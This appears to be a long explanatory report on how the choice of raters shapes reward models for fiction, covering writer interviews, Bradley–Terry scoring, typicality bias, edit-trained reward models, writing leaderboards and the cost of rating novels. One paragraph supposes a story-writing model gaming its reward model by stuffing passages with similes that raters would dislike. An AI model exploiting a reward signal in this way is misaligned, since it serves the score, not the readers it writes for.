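For *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, one of the researchers interviewed 21 of the 28 writers for about an hour each, a few weeks after the paired-passage judgements. A few days before the interview, each writer received 15 pairs of passages. In ten, another judge had preferred a machine's passage to the writer's own. In the other five, the writer had preferred a machine's passage to another person's.

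Many writers were shaken. One was "pretty horrified" and had thought she was better at distinguishing AI writing. Another, who edits high school essays and thought she was good at spotting AI-generated ones, found the fine-tuned passages frightening. She also called the model, line by line, "a competent writer who is sometimes kind of funny and understands irony". A third asked, "What's the thing that is mine alone?" and went back to his own work to look for something a machine couldn't imitate.

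Others looked for explanations that would make the result less disturbing. One reasoned that a model trained on much of an author's writing would naturally pick up that author's grammar and structure. Another contrasted the machine's polished first attempt with his own slow revision. Some valued writing for something other than the finished text. One described it as "a way of seeing or a way of thinking", which a person gives up by letting a machine do it.

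The interviews are good evidence of how writers react to learning that they preferred machine text, but poor evidence of how often they prefer it. The researchers showed writers only pairs in which they had chosen the machine passage, and left out those in which they had chosen the human one. A writer who saw fifteen pairs of the first kind and none of the second could easily conclude that her judgement was worse than it was. One of the prepared questions was also whether the discovery had affected her confidence in her ability to evaluate writing, which may have encouraged doubts.

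Learning who wrote a passage does not make the original judgement wrong. A writer who praised an image for its precision can reread it and check. The interviews instead call into question her belief that she could recognise machine writing, which is a separate skill from judging prose. The experts agreed closely on the fine-tuned passages, which suggests that they applied their standards consistently even when they were wrong about the author or had never considered who it was.

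The change in what some writers valued is harder to capture in a rating. If a story matters because a person used it to think through her own life, a reader in a blind evaluation can't assess that from the text. A panel of such writers might agree closely about the prose and still consider the result irrelevant to what they value.

### Suspicions about a short story prize

In 2026, a dispute arose over whether a machine had written winning stories in the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, an annual award for unpublished short fiction. Machine authorship has not been proven, so the dispute is not a clear test of whether experts can be trusted, even though Kaufman and Baer model expert judgement on prize committees.

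Even if the authorship were known, the prize would be a weak test of whether judges prefer machine writing. It has five regional winners. If, hypothetically, machines wrote 10% of the entries in every region and the judges had no preference either way, at least one of the five winners would be machine-written about 41% of the time. A single such winner would show that a machine story could satisfy the panel, but not that the judges generally preferred machine writing to human writing.

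A reader's impression is also poor grounds for an accusation, as the interviewed writers discovered about their own. Detection software can provide better evidence but can't settle every case. In the paired-passage experiment, Pangram flagged none of the 150 human passages, but its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2%. If people test hundreds of published stories and publicise only the flagged ones, some of the accused may be innocent. The software also missed nearly all of the fine-tuned passages, so a negative result wouldn't show that a person wrote the story.

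If a machine did write a winning story, the judges could still have been right about its prose despite being mistaken about its author. Whether the story should keep the prize would depend on the rules and on what the prize is meant to reward.

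## How the choice of raters enters a reward model

Engineers use preference data to train story-writing models. A typical record contains a prompt, two texts and the rater's choice, but doesn't show whether the rater was a novelist or a low-paid crowdworker. A reward model trained on such records learns a single set of preferences, which depends on the mix of raters.

### The Bradley–Terry model

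Reward models commonly rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Every text has a score, r, and the chance that a rater prefers text A to text B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A and B have equal scores, the chance that a rater prefers A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's score is one point higher and 88% if it is two points higher. Adding ten points to every score would not change these chances, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another.

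Engineers don't assign these scores by hand. They fit the reward model to the recorded choices in four steps:

1. They give the model both texts from one record, and it produces a score for each.
2. They use the formula to turn the scores into a predicted chance of the choice that the rater actually made.
3. They calculate the loss, −ln(predicted chance), which is near 0 for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one.
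4. They adjust the model slightly to reduce the loss, then repeat the process with the other records.

Suppose the model gives 0.5 to the story the rater chose and 1.0 to the one she rejected. These scores imply a 38% probability of her choice, and the loss is 0.97. Training raises the first score and lowers the second. It also shifts the scores of other stories with similar features, which is how the model can score stories that nobody has rated.

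This calculation doesn't include the rater's identity. If an editor prefers story A and a lay reader prefers story B, the model can't learn that their tastes differ. The best fit to those two preferences gives both stories the same score. Marco and colleagues criticise studies of machine-written fiction for similarly assuming that the raters in a group share one standard and that any differences between them are noise.

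### Pooling lay and expert choices

The paired-passage experiment provides realistic numbers for an example. When prompted models competed with MFA-trained writers on quality, lay readers chose the machine's passage about 57% of the time and experts about 27%. If experts supply a share e of the labels, the pooled rate is:

p = (1 − e) × 0.57 + e × 0.27

Rearranging the Bradley–Terry formula gives the score difference that best fits this rate:

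r_machine − r_human = ln(p / (1 − p))

| Share of labels from experts | Pooled rate for the machine's text | Machine's score minus human's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57% | 0.28 |
| 10% | 54% | 0.16 |
| 24% | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 42% | −0.32 |
| 100% | 27% | −0.99 |

With 10% expert labels, the reward model still scores the machine's text higher than human writing. The experts' strong preference for human writing reduces the machine's lead, but they supply too few labels to reverse it. Human writing scores higher once experts supply more than about 24% of the labels.

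In Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, experts supplied about 14% of the quality judgements for the prompted pairs. A reward model fitted to all of those judgements would therefore favour the machine's text, which raters preferred in about 53% of them.

Collecting more labels in the same proportions wouldn't help. After about 600 independent choices, a rate of 54% is already two standard errors from an even split, and further choices only make the majority's preference clearer. Careless raters are less of a problem because, if some click at random, the score difference shrinks towards zero but keeps its sign.

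The 24% threshold is an illustration from one experiment, and it varies even between the models tested. The same calculation gives 28% for GPT-4o's prompted passages and 59% for Claude's, which experts disliked much less. Lay readers were evenly divided on Gemini's passages, so adding even a small share of expert labels would make the combined labels favour the human writers. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the machine's passages, so any mixture of their labels would favour the machine.

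The example also treats machine and human writing as two uniform kinds of text, but a real reward model scores individual passages. Lay readers and experts presumably agree about many passages, such as one that contradicts itself in every paragraph. Where they agree, both groups' labels push the model in the same direction, so the mix of raters makes little difference.

A reward model for fiction can depend on a very small group of raters. The one in *EvolvR* learned largely from the taste of the three Mechanical Turk workers who supplied most of the ratings in the HANNA dataset.

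Reddit votes come from many more readers. Researchers have trained reward models on 43,827 pairs of stories from the forum r/WritingPrompts, where users vote on one another's work. On 2,480 test pairs, the best of these models matched readers' preferences 78% of the time, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest general-purpose model the researchers tried as a judge. Reward models can therefore learn a good deal about what this forum's users like. But those users chose to read amateur stories written to a prompt, and a literary editor might rank the same stories quite differently. Users' votes may also depend on how early a story appeared.

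### From a small majority to most of the output

When engineers train a story-writing model to score well with a reward model, they usually also penalise it for moving too far from the model they started with, since it might otherwise find strange texts that score well by accident. The goal is to maximise:

average reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In theory, the best solution is:

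new probability of a text ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

Suppose the starting model writes equal numbers of two kinds of passage, one like the prompted models' and one like the MFA-trained writers'. With 10% expert labels, the first kind scores 0.16 higher. If β is 1, the trained model will write the first kind 54% of the time, as often as the raters chose it. This rises to 83% if β is 0.1 and 96% if β is 0.05. A kind of passage that raters only narrowly prefer can therefore make up nearly all of the output, although real training only approximates these figures.

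An all-expert panel would also narrow the model's output. With only expert labels and a β of 0.1, more than 99.9% of the trained model's passages would be of the kind experts preferred. Changing the raters changes which kind of writing the model mostly produces, and because experts agree with one another more than lay readers do, their labels can narrow the output even further.

Training can also lead the story-writing model to produce text unlike anything the raters saw. If raters slightly preferred passages with two similes to passages with one, the reward model may have learned that more similes are better. The story-writing model could then score well by writing passages with ten, even if every rater would have disliked them.

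### Typicality bias

The pooled example assumes that raters prefer one kind of text but doesn't explain why they do. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose in *Verbalized Sampling* that part of the reason is typicality bias, a tendency to favour familiar text. They base this on psychology research, including findings that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

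To measure typicality, they use a base model, a language model that has learned to predict large amounts of text but has had no further training to follow instructions or please raters. A phrase such as "her heart pounded" gets a high probability from such a model because similar phrases are common in its training data. They then split the reward into two parts:

reward = true quality + α × ln(base model's probability of the text)

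If α is above zero, a more typical text gets a higher reward than an equally good but less typical one.

*Verbalized Sampling* tested this on HelpSteer, a set of human ratings of AI assistants' answers. The test used 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that had equal marks for correctness. The researchers checked whether the answer to which a base model assigned the higher probability also got the higher mark for overall helpfulness. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. If two answers were otherwise equally likely to be preferred, the one that was more typical by one standard deviation would be preferred roughly 59% of the time.

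Substituting the two-part reward into the solution above gives:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ × e^(true quality / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

When several texts are equally good, only the first factor distinguishes them. Suppose a base model opens a story about a lighthouse with a storm 50% of the time, a keeper's diary 30% and a tax inspection 20%, and all three openings are equally good. If γ is 3, the trained model will open with the storm 78% of the time, the diary 17% and the tax inspection 5%. Zhang and colleagues argue that this matters most in tasks such as creative writing, where many answers can be equally good. The extreme case, in which a model gives nearly the same answer every time, is called mode collapse.

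The measured values of α can't be used directly in this formula. The researchers estimated them from the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text, which is far larger in magnitude for a long answer. The estimates are good evidence that typical answers got better marks, but they don't show how much narrower a trained model's output will be.

It is also unclear how much of α is bias. Two answers can be equally correct while one is better organised and easier to follow, and a base model might well assign that one a higher probability. Raters who mark it as more helpful are then responding to a real difference in quality.

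The result may not hold for fiction, because HelpSteer contains assistants' answers. A reader who wants to know how to reset a router has good reason to prefer a conventional answer, but may want something less predictable from a short story. The evidence on lay readers and fiction is mixed. They gave lower ratings to unusual content in the five-sentence stories, which fits a preference for the typical, but predictability mattered no more to Marco and colleagues' mainly lay cluster than to the mainly expert one.

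### Changes in wording

Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, measured the originality of models' wording. They had models write several paragraphs of a novel from an opening sentence, then searched about 900 million web documents for matching strings of words. For a minimum length L, they calculated the share of words in a text that are not part of any matching string of at least L words.

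Suppose the longest match in a ten-word sentence is six words. When the minimum match length L is 5 or 6, those six words count as unoriginal, and the share of original words is 0.4. When L is 7 or more, the share is 1. The Creativity Index is the sum of these shares over a range of L, so it is higher when more of the wording is new.

Lu and colleagues compared three base models (GPT, LLaMA 2 and OLMo) with versions trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses a reward model as described above. The 30.1% average drop in originality mentioned at the start counts only exact matches with existing text. When close paraphrases were also counted, the drop was 8.9%. The training therefore reduced originality of wording much more than originality of content.

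The same difference appears in a rough comparison with professional authors. If a trained model's index for novel writing is set at 100, the reported percentages put the base models at about 143 and the human authors at about 152. With paraphrases included, the base models are at about 110 and the authors at about 203. These figures are approximate because the averages cover slightly different sets of models. They suggest that preference training could account for much of the gap between machines and authors in exact wording, but little of the gap when paraphrases are included.

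Asking ChatGPT for originality did not undo the change. When Lu and colleagues gave it instructions such as "be bold and creative", its index did not change significantly.

A higher index doesn't necessarily mean better writing. A string of random words would score very well because it would match almost nothing on the web. Base models also tend to wander more than trained ones, so some of their lead could come from sentences that nobody else has written because they make little sense. Classic literature scores 21.6% higher than popular young adult fiction, which is a plausible difference, but it doesn't show that the index would rank two drafts of the same story correctly.

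### Changes in variety

Zhang and colleagues instead studied how much a model's texts resemble one another. They had models write 30 texts for each of 100 prompts and measured the similarity in meaning between every pair. A score of 100% would mean the texts had as little in common as the measure allows. Stories written in response to ordinary requests averaged 22.2%.

Verbalized Sampling then changed only the request, asking the model for five stories at once, each with an estimate of its probability. This technique, which gives the paper its title, raised the average diversity of the stories to 34.7%. Human raters also found the stories less alike, rating pairs 3.06 for dissimilarity on a four-point scale, up from 2.74. The average quality score fell slightly, from 59.3 to 56.5, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave those scores, so they are weak evidence of what lay readers or experts would think.

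*Verbalized Sampling* reports that its method recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity in creative writing. The trained models could therefore still produce much of that variety, and training had mainly changed what they write by default. This helps writers who want more options, but most people will probably ask for just one story.

Training doesn't always make a model's output too uniform. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compares the average similarity among a model's outputs with that among the texts they are supposed to resemble. Depending on the model and the dataset, the outputs can be more varied than those texts. A model's output can therefore be less varied than its base model's without being less varied than human writing.

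### Whether lay raters cause these changes

There is good evidence that models use less original wording after this training, and usually write with less variety. The evidence that lay raters are responsible is much weaker. Lu and colleagues only speculate that the models learned styles that people prefer, and they did not compare different groups of raters. Their models had also been through other training stages, including learning to imitate sample answers to instructions, so the 30.1% drop includes the effects of those stages as well as of preference data.

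Those other stages could cause much of the narrowing. *Verbalized Sampling* notes that imitating sample answers and the rigid format of a chat can each reduce diversity. It also cites a 2024 analysis by Xiao and others, which found that the usual training method amplifies common responses. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that on a much simpler task, choosing evenly among several options, models gave the same one more than 94% of the time. In some cases, the raw scores made one option over a million times as likely as another. The paper attributes this to training models to follow instructions. Raters' literary taste is unlikely to explain a failure to choose evenly, so at least some of the narrowing probably has nothing to do with how they judge prose.

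Model raters also lean towards typical text. Zhang and colleagues checked how often five base models gave a higher probability to the preferred answer in several datasets. The rate was about 52% to 56% for summaries that people had compared, and about 58% to 60% for answers that GPT-4 had rated. The texts differed, so this doesn't prove that GPT-4 has the stronger bias, but it isn't clear that replacing crowdworkers with a model judge would remove the bias.

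Lay readers like the prose of prompted models, which suggests that using their labels in future training would reward such prose. This doesn't show that earlier lay labels produced it, because people can like a style that arose for other reasons. Experts might share the bias towards typical text to some extent, since they too find familiar prose easier to read.

A direct test would train two copies of the same model, one on lay readers' choices and the other on experts' choices between the same pairs of stories, with everything else unchanged. If both copies lost the same amount of originality and variety, the likely cause would be the training method or a bias common to both groups. If only the lay-trained copy filled its stories with stock phrases, the likely cause would be the raters. Experts choose more consistently than lay readers, so their reward model would have larger score differences,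 and the same β would push their copy further from the starting point. That alone could leave the expert-trained copy with less variety, so the researchers would have to correct for the difference in agreement within each group.

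## Choosing whose feedback trains a creative model

A developer that wants its model to write better fiction has to decide whose judgement to train on and in what form. It can ask readers to choose between texts, ask experts to answer questions about a text or edit the model's drafts, or skip ratings and train on published books. The prices below come from the experiments in earlier sections and the studies discussed here. Prices for ratings and edits are for one person's work.

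| Approach | What people supply | Example of the cost | What training then rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay preferences | A choice between two passages | About $1 for four minutes' work | Appeal to readers like those hired |
| Expert preferences | The same choice, made by trained writers | $7.50 per comparison | Appeal to trained writers |
| Expert rubric | Answers to fixed questions about one text | $20 per short story | Meeting the rubric's criteria |
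| Expert edits | A corrected version of the model's draft | $4 per paragraph | Freedom from the faults that editors remove |
| Separate reward models | Choices sorted by audience | One set of labels per audience | Appeal to the audience the developer selects |
| Published books | Nothing new | $25 to $276 per author | Resemblance to that author's prose |

### Edits by professional writers

A pairwise comparison doesn't show how good either text is, and it may not show what the rater liked, because the two texts can differ in many ways. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, tried to avoid both problems by paying writers to edit machine-written paragraphs. The edited version counts as preferred to the original, and the two differ only where the writer changed something.

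GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B wrote the paragraphs, about four-fifths of which were fiction. The models had been instructed to avoid clichés and ornamental language. Eight MFA-trained writers first edited 200 paragraphs and described the faults in their own words. The researchers sorted these descriptions into seven categories: clichés, unnecessary exposition, purple (overly ornate) prose, poor sentence structure, lack of specific detail, awkward wording and inconsistent tense.

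Eighteen writers then made 8,035 edits to 1,057 paragraphs averaging 205 words. They earned $100 for each batch of 25 paragraphs, which took about three hours. Payments to writers therefore totaled about $4,200, or 53 cents per edit. Awkward wording accounted for 28% of the edits, sentence structure for 20%, unnecessary exposition for 18% and clichés for 17%, and the proportions were similar for all three models.

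Only 8% of the edits added a substantial amount of text, so a model trained on them gets far more examples of repairing and cutting than of inventing. When the researchers had language models edit the paragraphs, the models were also worst at adding good detail. One paragraph about a woman kept awake by noise included the sentence, "Her irritation slowly morphed into a strange, disconnected calm." The writer gave her a reason to feel calm by adding her thought that someone else must be awake too. The model only described the calm at greater length, calling the thumping hypnotic and saying it lulled her into a trance.

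Editors make different changes to the same text. Three writers who edited the same 50 paragraphs averaged 9.4, 6.3 and 6.0 edits per paragraph. They agreed more on which passages had problems than on what the problems were. The stretches of text they marked overlapped by 0.57 on a scale where 1 is complete overlap, but by only 0.23 when a match also required naming the same fault.

Twelve of the eighteen writers later ranked three versions of each paragraph without knowing which was which, and none ranked paragraphs they had edited. On average, the writers' edits ranked 1.5 (1 is best), the language models' edits 2.0 and the unedited originals 2.5. These judges had spent hours looking for the seven faults, so they may have noticed those faults more readily than other trained writers would.

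### A reward model that learns from edits

The collection had 1,282 pairs by the time of *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025), which used 1,000 of them to train a reward model. The model was trained on which version in each pair was better and on the scores from 1 to 10 that the editor had given the paragraph before and after editing. The researchers then tested it on 4,729 comparisons from five datasets. The table shows how often three judges agreed with the human verdicts. One of the judges is Pangram, an AI-text detector that does not measure quality.

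| Test set | Texts compared | Whose verdicts | Edit-trained model | GPT-4o | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Human and machine | Experts | 99.8% | 7.5% | 100% |
| *Art or Artifice?* | Human and machine, or two machine texts | Experts | 80.6% | 56.2% | 72.6% |
| Edited paragraphs | Machine drafts and edited versions | Experts | 72.6% | 37.8% | 56.5% |
| Style Mimic | Two human texts | Experts | 67.3% | 47.7% | 47.3% |
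| LM Arena | Two machine texts | The site's users | 51.0% | 55.4% | 48.4% |

The paper's headline figure of 74.3% is the average of the scores on the five sets, while counting every comparison equally gives 70.0%. The near-perfect score on Synthetic Mirror is weak evidence of literary judgement, because a model can get that score just by recognising machine text, as Pangram did. Style Mimic is a better test, since it compares passages by award-winning authors with MFA students' imitations. The edit-trained model did well above chance there, but o1, an OpenAI reasoning model without this training, did about as well (68.7%).

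The last row matters most for choosing raters. The 51.0% on LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) is no better than guessing, so a reward model that predicts experts' verdicts fairly well can be almost useless for predicting what this site's users will choose. Either the users want different things or their votes are inconsistent. Inconsistency is probably part of the explanation, since even the best judge on this set, OpenAI's o3, agreed with the users only 59.6% of the time.

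The researchers also used the reward model to choose between edits. They took 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing text, had a language model edit each one 20 times, and discarded any edit that scored below the draft. Nine professional writers then ranked the draft, a randomly chosen edit and the highest-scoring edit. The average ranks were 2.26, 2.09 and 1.58, so choosing the highest-scoring edit helped much more than editing alone. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring of two versions only 55% of the time when their scores differed by half a point or less, but 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points.

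Trained writers judged the results in both studies, so the evidence shows that writers like text repaired to writers' standards, but not whether lay readers do. Lay readers may well like it, since they preferred the fine-tuned GPT-4o's passages, which had few clichés, even more strongly than the experts did. But they might want some of the explanations that editors cut.

For a later analysis, the researchers added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors to the training data and gave each a score of 10. They gave 7.5 to each of 80 paragraphs that MFA students had published in literary magazines. They assigned these scores themselves, without ratings from readers. The retrained model gave passages by 50 acclaimed authors a median score of 8.9, compared with 4.8 to 6.6 for passages that language models wrote from short prompts. Most of the 50 were not among the five in the training data,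 so the model had learned something general about such prose. But the gap is partly a result of the researchers' decision to give prestigious literary writing the highest training scores.

### Experts as examiners

Developers can also save experts for testing a reward model, as with WritingPreferenceBench, a set of paired texts scored with a rubric. According to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), eleven professional evaluators spent eight hours learning to apply the rubric consistently, then scored texts from 0 to 3 for creativity, style and emotional resonance. At $32 an hour, the rate for the experts in *Art or Artifice?*, those eight hours alone would cost about $2,800 for the group. The paired texts are similar in length and free of grammatical and factual errors, so a reward model can't succeed by picking the longer or more correct one. *Beyond Correctness*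 (2025) uses the set to test seven reward models and fourteen language models acting as judges.

Preparing evaluators with a rubric makes their scores easier to compare, but it moves authority from them to whoever wrote the rubric. Kaufman and Baer would object that it removes the expertise the researchers were paying for.

*Rewarding Creativity* (2026) instead had expert screenwriters choose between stories and explain their choices, which produced 500 pairs for testing a storytelling reward model. At $7.50 a choice, judging each pair once would cost $3,750. A developer that trains on cheap lay preferences could afford a test of this size to measure how far its reward model departs from expert taste. However, the screenwriters' criteria included dramatic impact, and a panel of poets might have produced a very different test.

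### A data company's leaderboard

Surge AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers, now uses professional writers to rank models on a leaderboard. Its judges include screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and copy-editors, whom it chose partly for their record on its platform. They made more than 5,000 blind comparisons.

Surge argues that the cheaper alternatives reward prose that only looks impressive. It claims that LM Arena's users often vote after a few seconds, and reports that EQ-Bench, a leaderboard judged by a language model, agreed with expert writers "as little as 43% of the time". In one example, a user wanted a story in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. EQ-Bench's judge preferred a version that had four metaphors in its first five sentences, by a Surge writer's count, and rated it better at avoiding clichés.

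Surge has a commercial interest in these conclusions because they are reasons to pay for its raters. It gives no voting times to support its claim about LM Arena, and 43% is the lowest agreement it found, not the average. Still, its complaint about automatic judges is consistent with independent research. *Art or Artifice?*, for example, found near-zero agreement between experts and models.

By August 2026, Surge AI's *Hemingway-bench* ranked 35 models, with Claude Fable 5 first at 1118 points and Gemini 3.6 Flash second at 1075. If the points follow the Elo scale, which many such leaderboards use, the Bradley–Terry formula applies again, and a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Claude Fable 5 would then beat Gemini 3.6 Flash 56% of the time and the last model, Nova 2 Pro, 89% of the time. The second- to tenth-place models are within 29 points of one another, so the second would beat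 the tenth only 54% of the time.

The ranking also combines fiction with business and everyday writing, such as emails to landlords. Surge describes one version of GPT-5.2 as excellent at professional emails but weak at more creative tasks. A developer of a story-writing model would need the results for fiction alone.

Hiring raters through the same companies could also make different models write alike. *Can AI writing be salvaged?* suggests this as one reason the three models it studied had such similar faults. It states that their developers all bought preference data from Scale AI and very likely shared some raters, but it doesn't test whether this caused the similarity.

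### Separate reward models for different audiences

A developer that records who made each choice can train one reward model on lay readers' choices and another on experts'. In the earlier example with prompted models, the lay reward model would score the machine's kind of passage 0.28 higher than the human kind, and the expert one would score it 0.99 lower. The developer can then combine the scores:

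combined score = w × lay score + (1 − w) × expert score

The machine's kind of passage scores higher only if w, the weight on lay taste, is above about 0.78. With separate models, the developer can choose w regardless of the mix of raters it hired, and can change it without collecting new labels.

A single story-writing model can serve two audiences. It could write 20 versions of a scene, as in the editing experiment, and the developer could use a different reward model to choose the version for each audience. For a mixed audience, the developer could drop every version that lay readers would probably like less than the first draft, then choose the remaining version with the highest expert score. This rule sets a minimum for lay readers, whereas averaging the two groups' scores can hide a strong dislike in one group.

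Each audience needs its own labels, and lay readers need more of them because they agree with each other less. Fans of crime novels and fans of romance are both lay readers, but they may disagree with each other as much as either group does with MFA graduates. Collecting separate labels for each group would raise the cost. Asking users what kind of story they want would be a better way to select a reward model than guessing from their age or education.

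### Published books

Fine-tuning on an author's books needs no raters during training, because editors and publishers have already selected the text. In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, fine-tuning cost $25 to $276 per author, depending mainly on how much the author had written. These figures exclude any payment to the author for permission.

Compared with prompting, fine-tuning made readers prefer the machine's passage on quality more often for 24 of the 30 authors, but the change ranged from −14.1 to +46.1 percentage points. A developer would still need raters to find out which models had failed to improve. The method also teaches a model one author's style, which is of limited use to a novelist who wants help writing in her own.

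### The cost of rating a novel

All these methods are easiest to apply to short texts. At 250 words a minute, a 100,000-word novel takes 400 minutes to read. At $32 an hour, that would cost about $213 per expert, or about $640 for three, not counting time spent answering questions. The $4,200 that paid for 1,057 edited paragraphs would pay three experts to judge six or seven novels.

Lay readers might not be cheaper than experts. At $15 an hour, each would earn $100 for reading the novel. If they agreed as little about novels as they did about the prompted passages, a verdict as stable as three experts' would require 24 lay readers and cost $2,400.

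Adding up scores for separate passages doesn't work as a way to rate a novel. If raters judge each passage in isolation, shuffling the chapters doesn't change the total. A detective story that names the murderer in chapter three would score as well as one that saves the name for the end. Pacing depends on what comes before and after a scene, and a character's change is visible only by comparing earlier and later scenes. A joke that is funny in one passage may also become tiresome when the book repeats it twenty times. Training a model on such scores would reward it for making every passage a climax.

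Comparing all of two novels in 450-word pieces would take about 222 comparisons and cost about $5,000, with three experts paid $7.50 each per comparison. Having three experts read both novels in full would cost $1,280. The pieces cost more because the $7.50 also pays for a written explanation of every choice. Passage ratings save money only when the developer samples a few passages, and a sample can easily miss the ending.

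Yang and Jin (2025), in *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, consider it impractical to hire people to rate many book-length texts. They instead used existing ratings and 340,000 reader reviews from Goodreads for 600 newly published novels. Among the aspects of the books themselves, plot and characters had the most influence on overall ratings, and both are hard to judge from an excerpt.

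They also had language models evaluate the novels in three ways: scoring each chapter and averaging the scores, revising one overall verdict after each chapter, and scoring a summary with sample passages. Averaged chapter scores and summary-based scores matched readers' ratings best. The model had a summary of the earlier chapters each time it scored a new one, so its scores could reflect a repeated scene or a change in a character. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the argument against adding up passages. Published novels have also been through selection and editing, so few of them are likely to have good chapters in a senseless order, though a machine-written novel might. Surge AI reports that even leading models make continuity errors within a scene, such as having a character sit down in a diner booth and later fall out of a chair.

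Yang and Jin then trained their own judge, NovelCritique, on 176,000 of the reviews. To make strict and generous reviewers comparable, they adjusted each rating:

adjusted rating = (rating − reviewer's average) / reviewer's spread × site's spread + site's average

If a strict reviewer averages 3 stars with a standard deviation of 1, and the site averages 4 with a standard deviation of 0.8, her 4-star rating becomes 4.8 when rescaled to the site's average and spread. NovelCritique matched Goodreads ratings better than GPT-4o did, so it is close to being an audience-specific reward model for novels. Its audience is people who chose a book, knew who wrote it and cared enough to write a review. Unlike most hired raters, they have read the ending, but they may respond differently to a novel written by a machine.

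A developer could combine these methods by using a model such as NovelCritique to reject weak drafts and paying people to read only the few that remain. There would be too few human judgments to train a reward model from scratch, but they could show whether the screening model had started to give high scores to novels that readers would not finish.

### Matching the raters to the aim

A company that makes bedtime stories or romance serials has good reason to train on the choices of people who read them, though experts would still help catch contradictions and clichéd openings.

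A company that makes an editing tool for novelists has stronger reasons to pay for experts, because its customers are trained writers or want to write like them. Expert edits are especially useful here because they show what to change, not just which version is better. But the company should hire editors from several traditions, or its tool may push every manuscript towards the style of American MFA programmes.

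The developer of a general chatbot can't choose one audience so easily, because the same model may write a birthday poem for one user and a literary short story for another. A separate reward model for each audience is most useful here, provided the developer can pay for enough labels to train each one. If it can afford only one, some users will get stories that suit other people's taste.

In all three cases, the developer should say whose taste its score represents. "Our model scores 8.6 for creative writing" leaves out who the raters were and what they read. If the developer instead reports that MFA-trained American writers preferred the model's 200-word paragraphs to its predecessor's 66% of the time, a crime novelist can see that nobody has yet checked whether readers of crime novels would agree.
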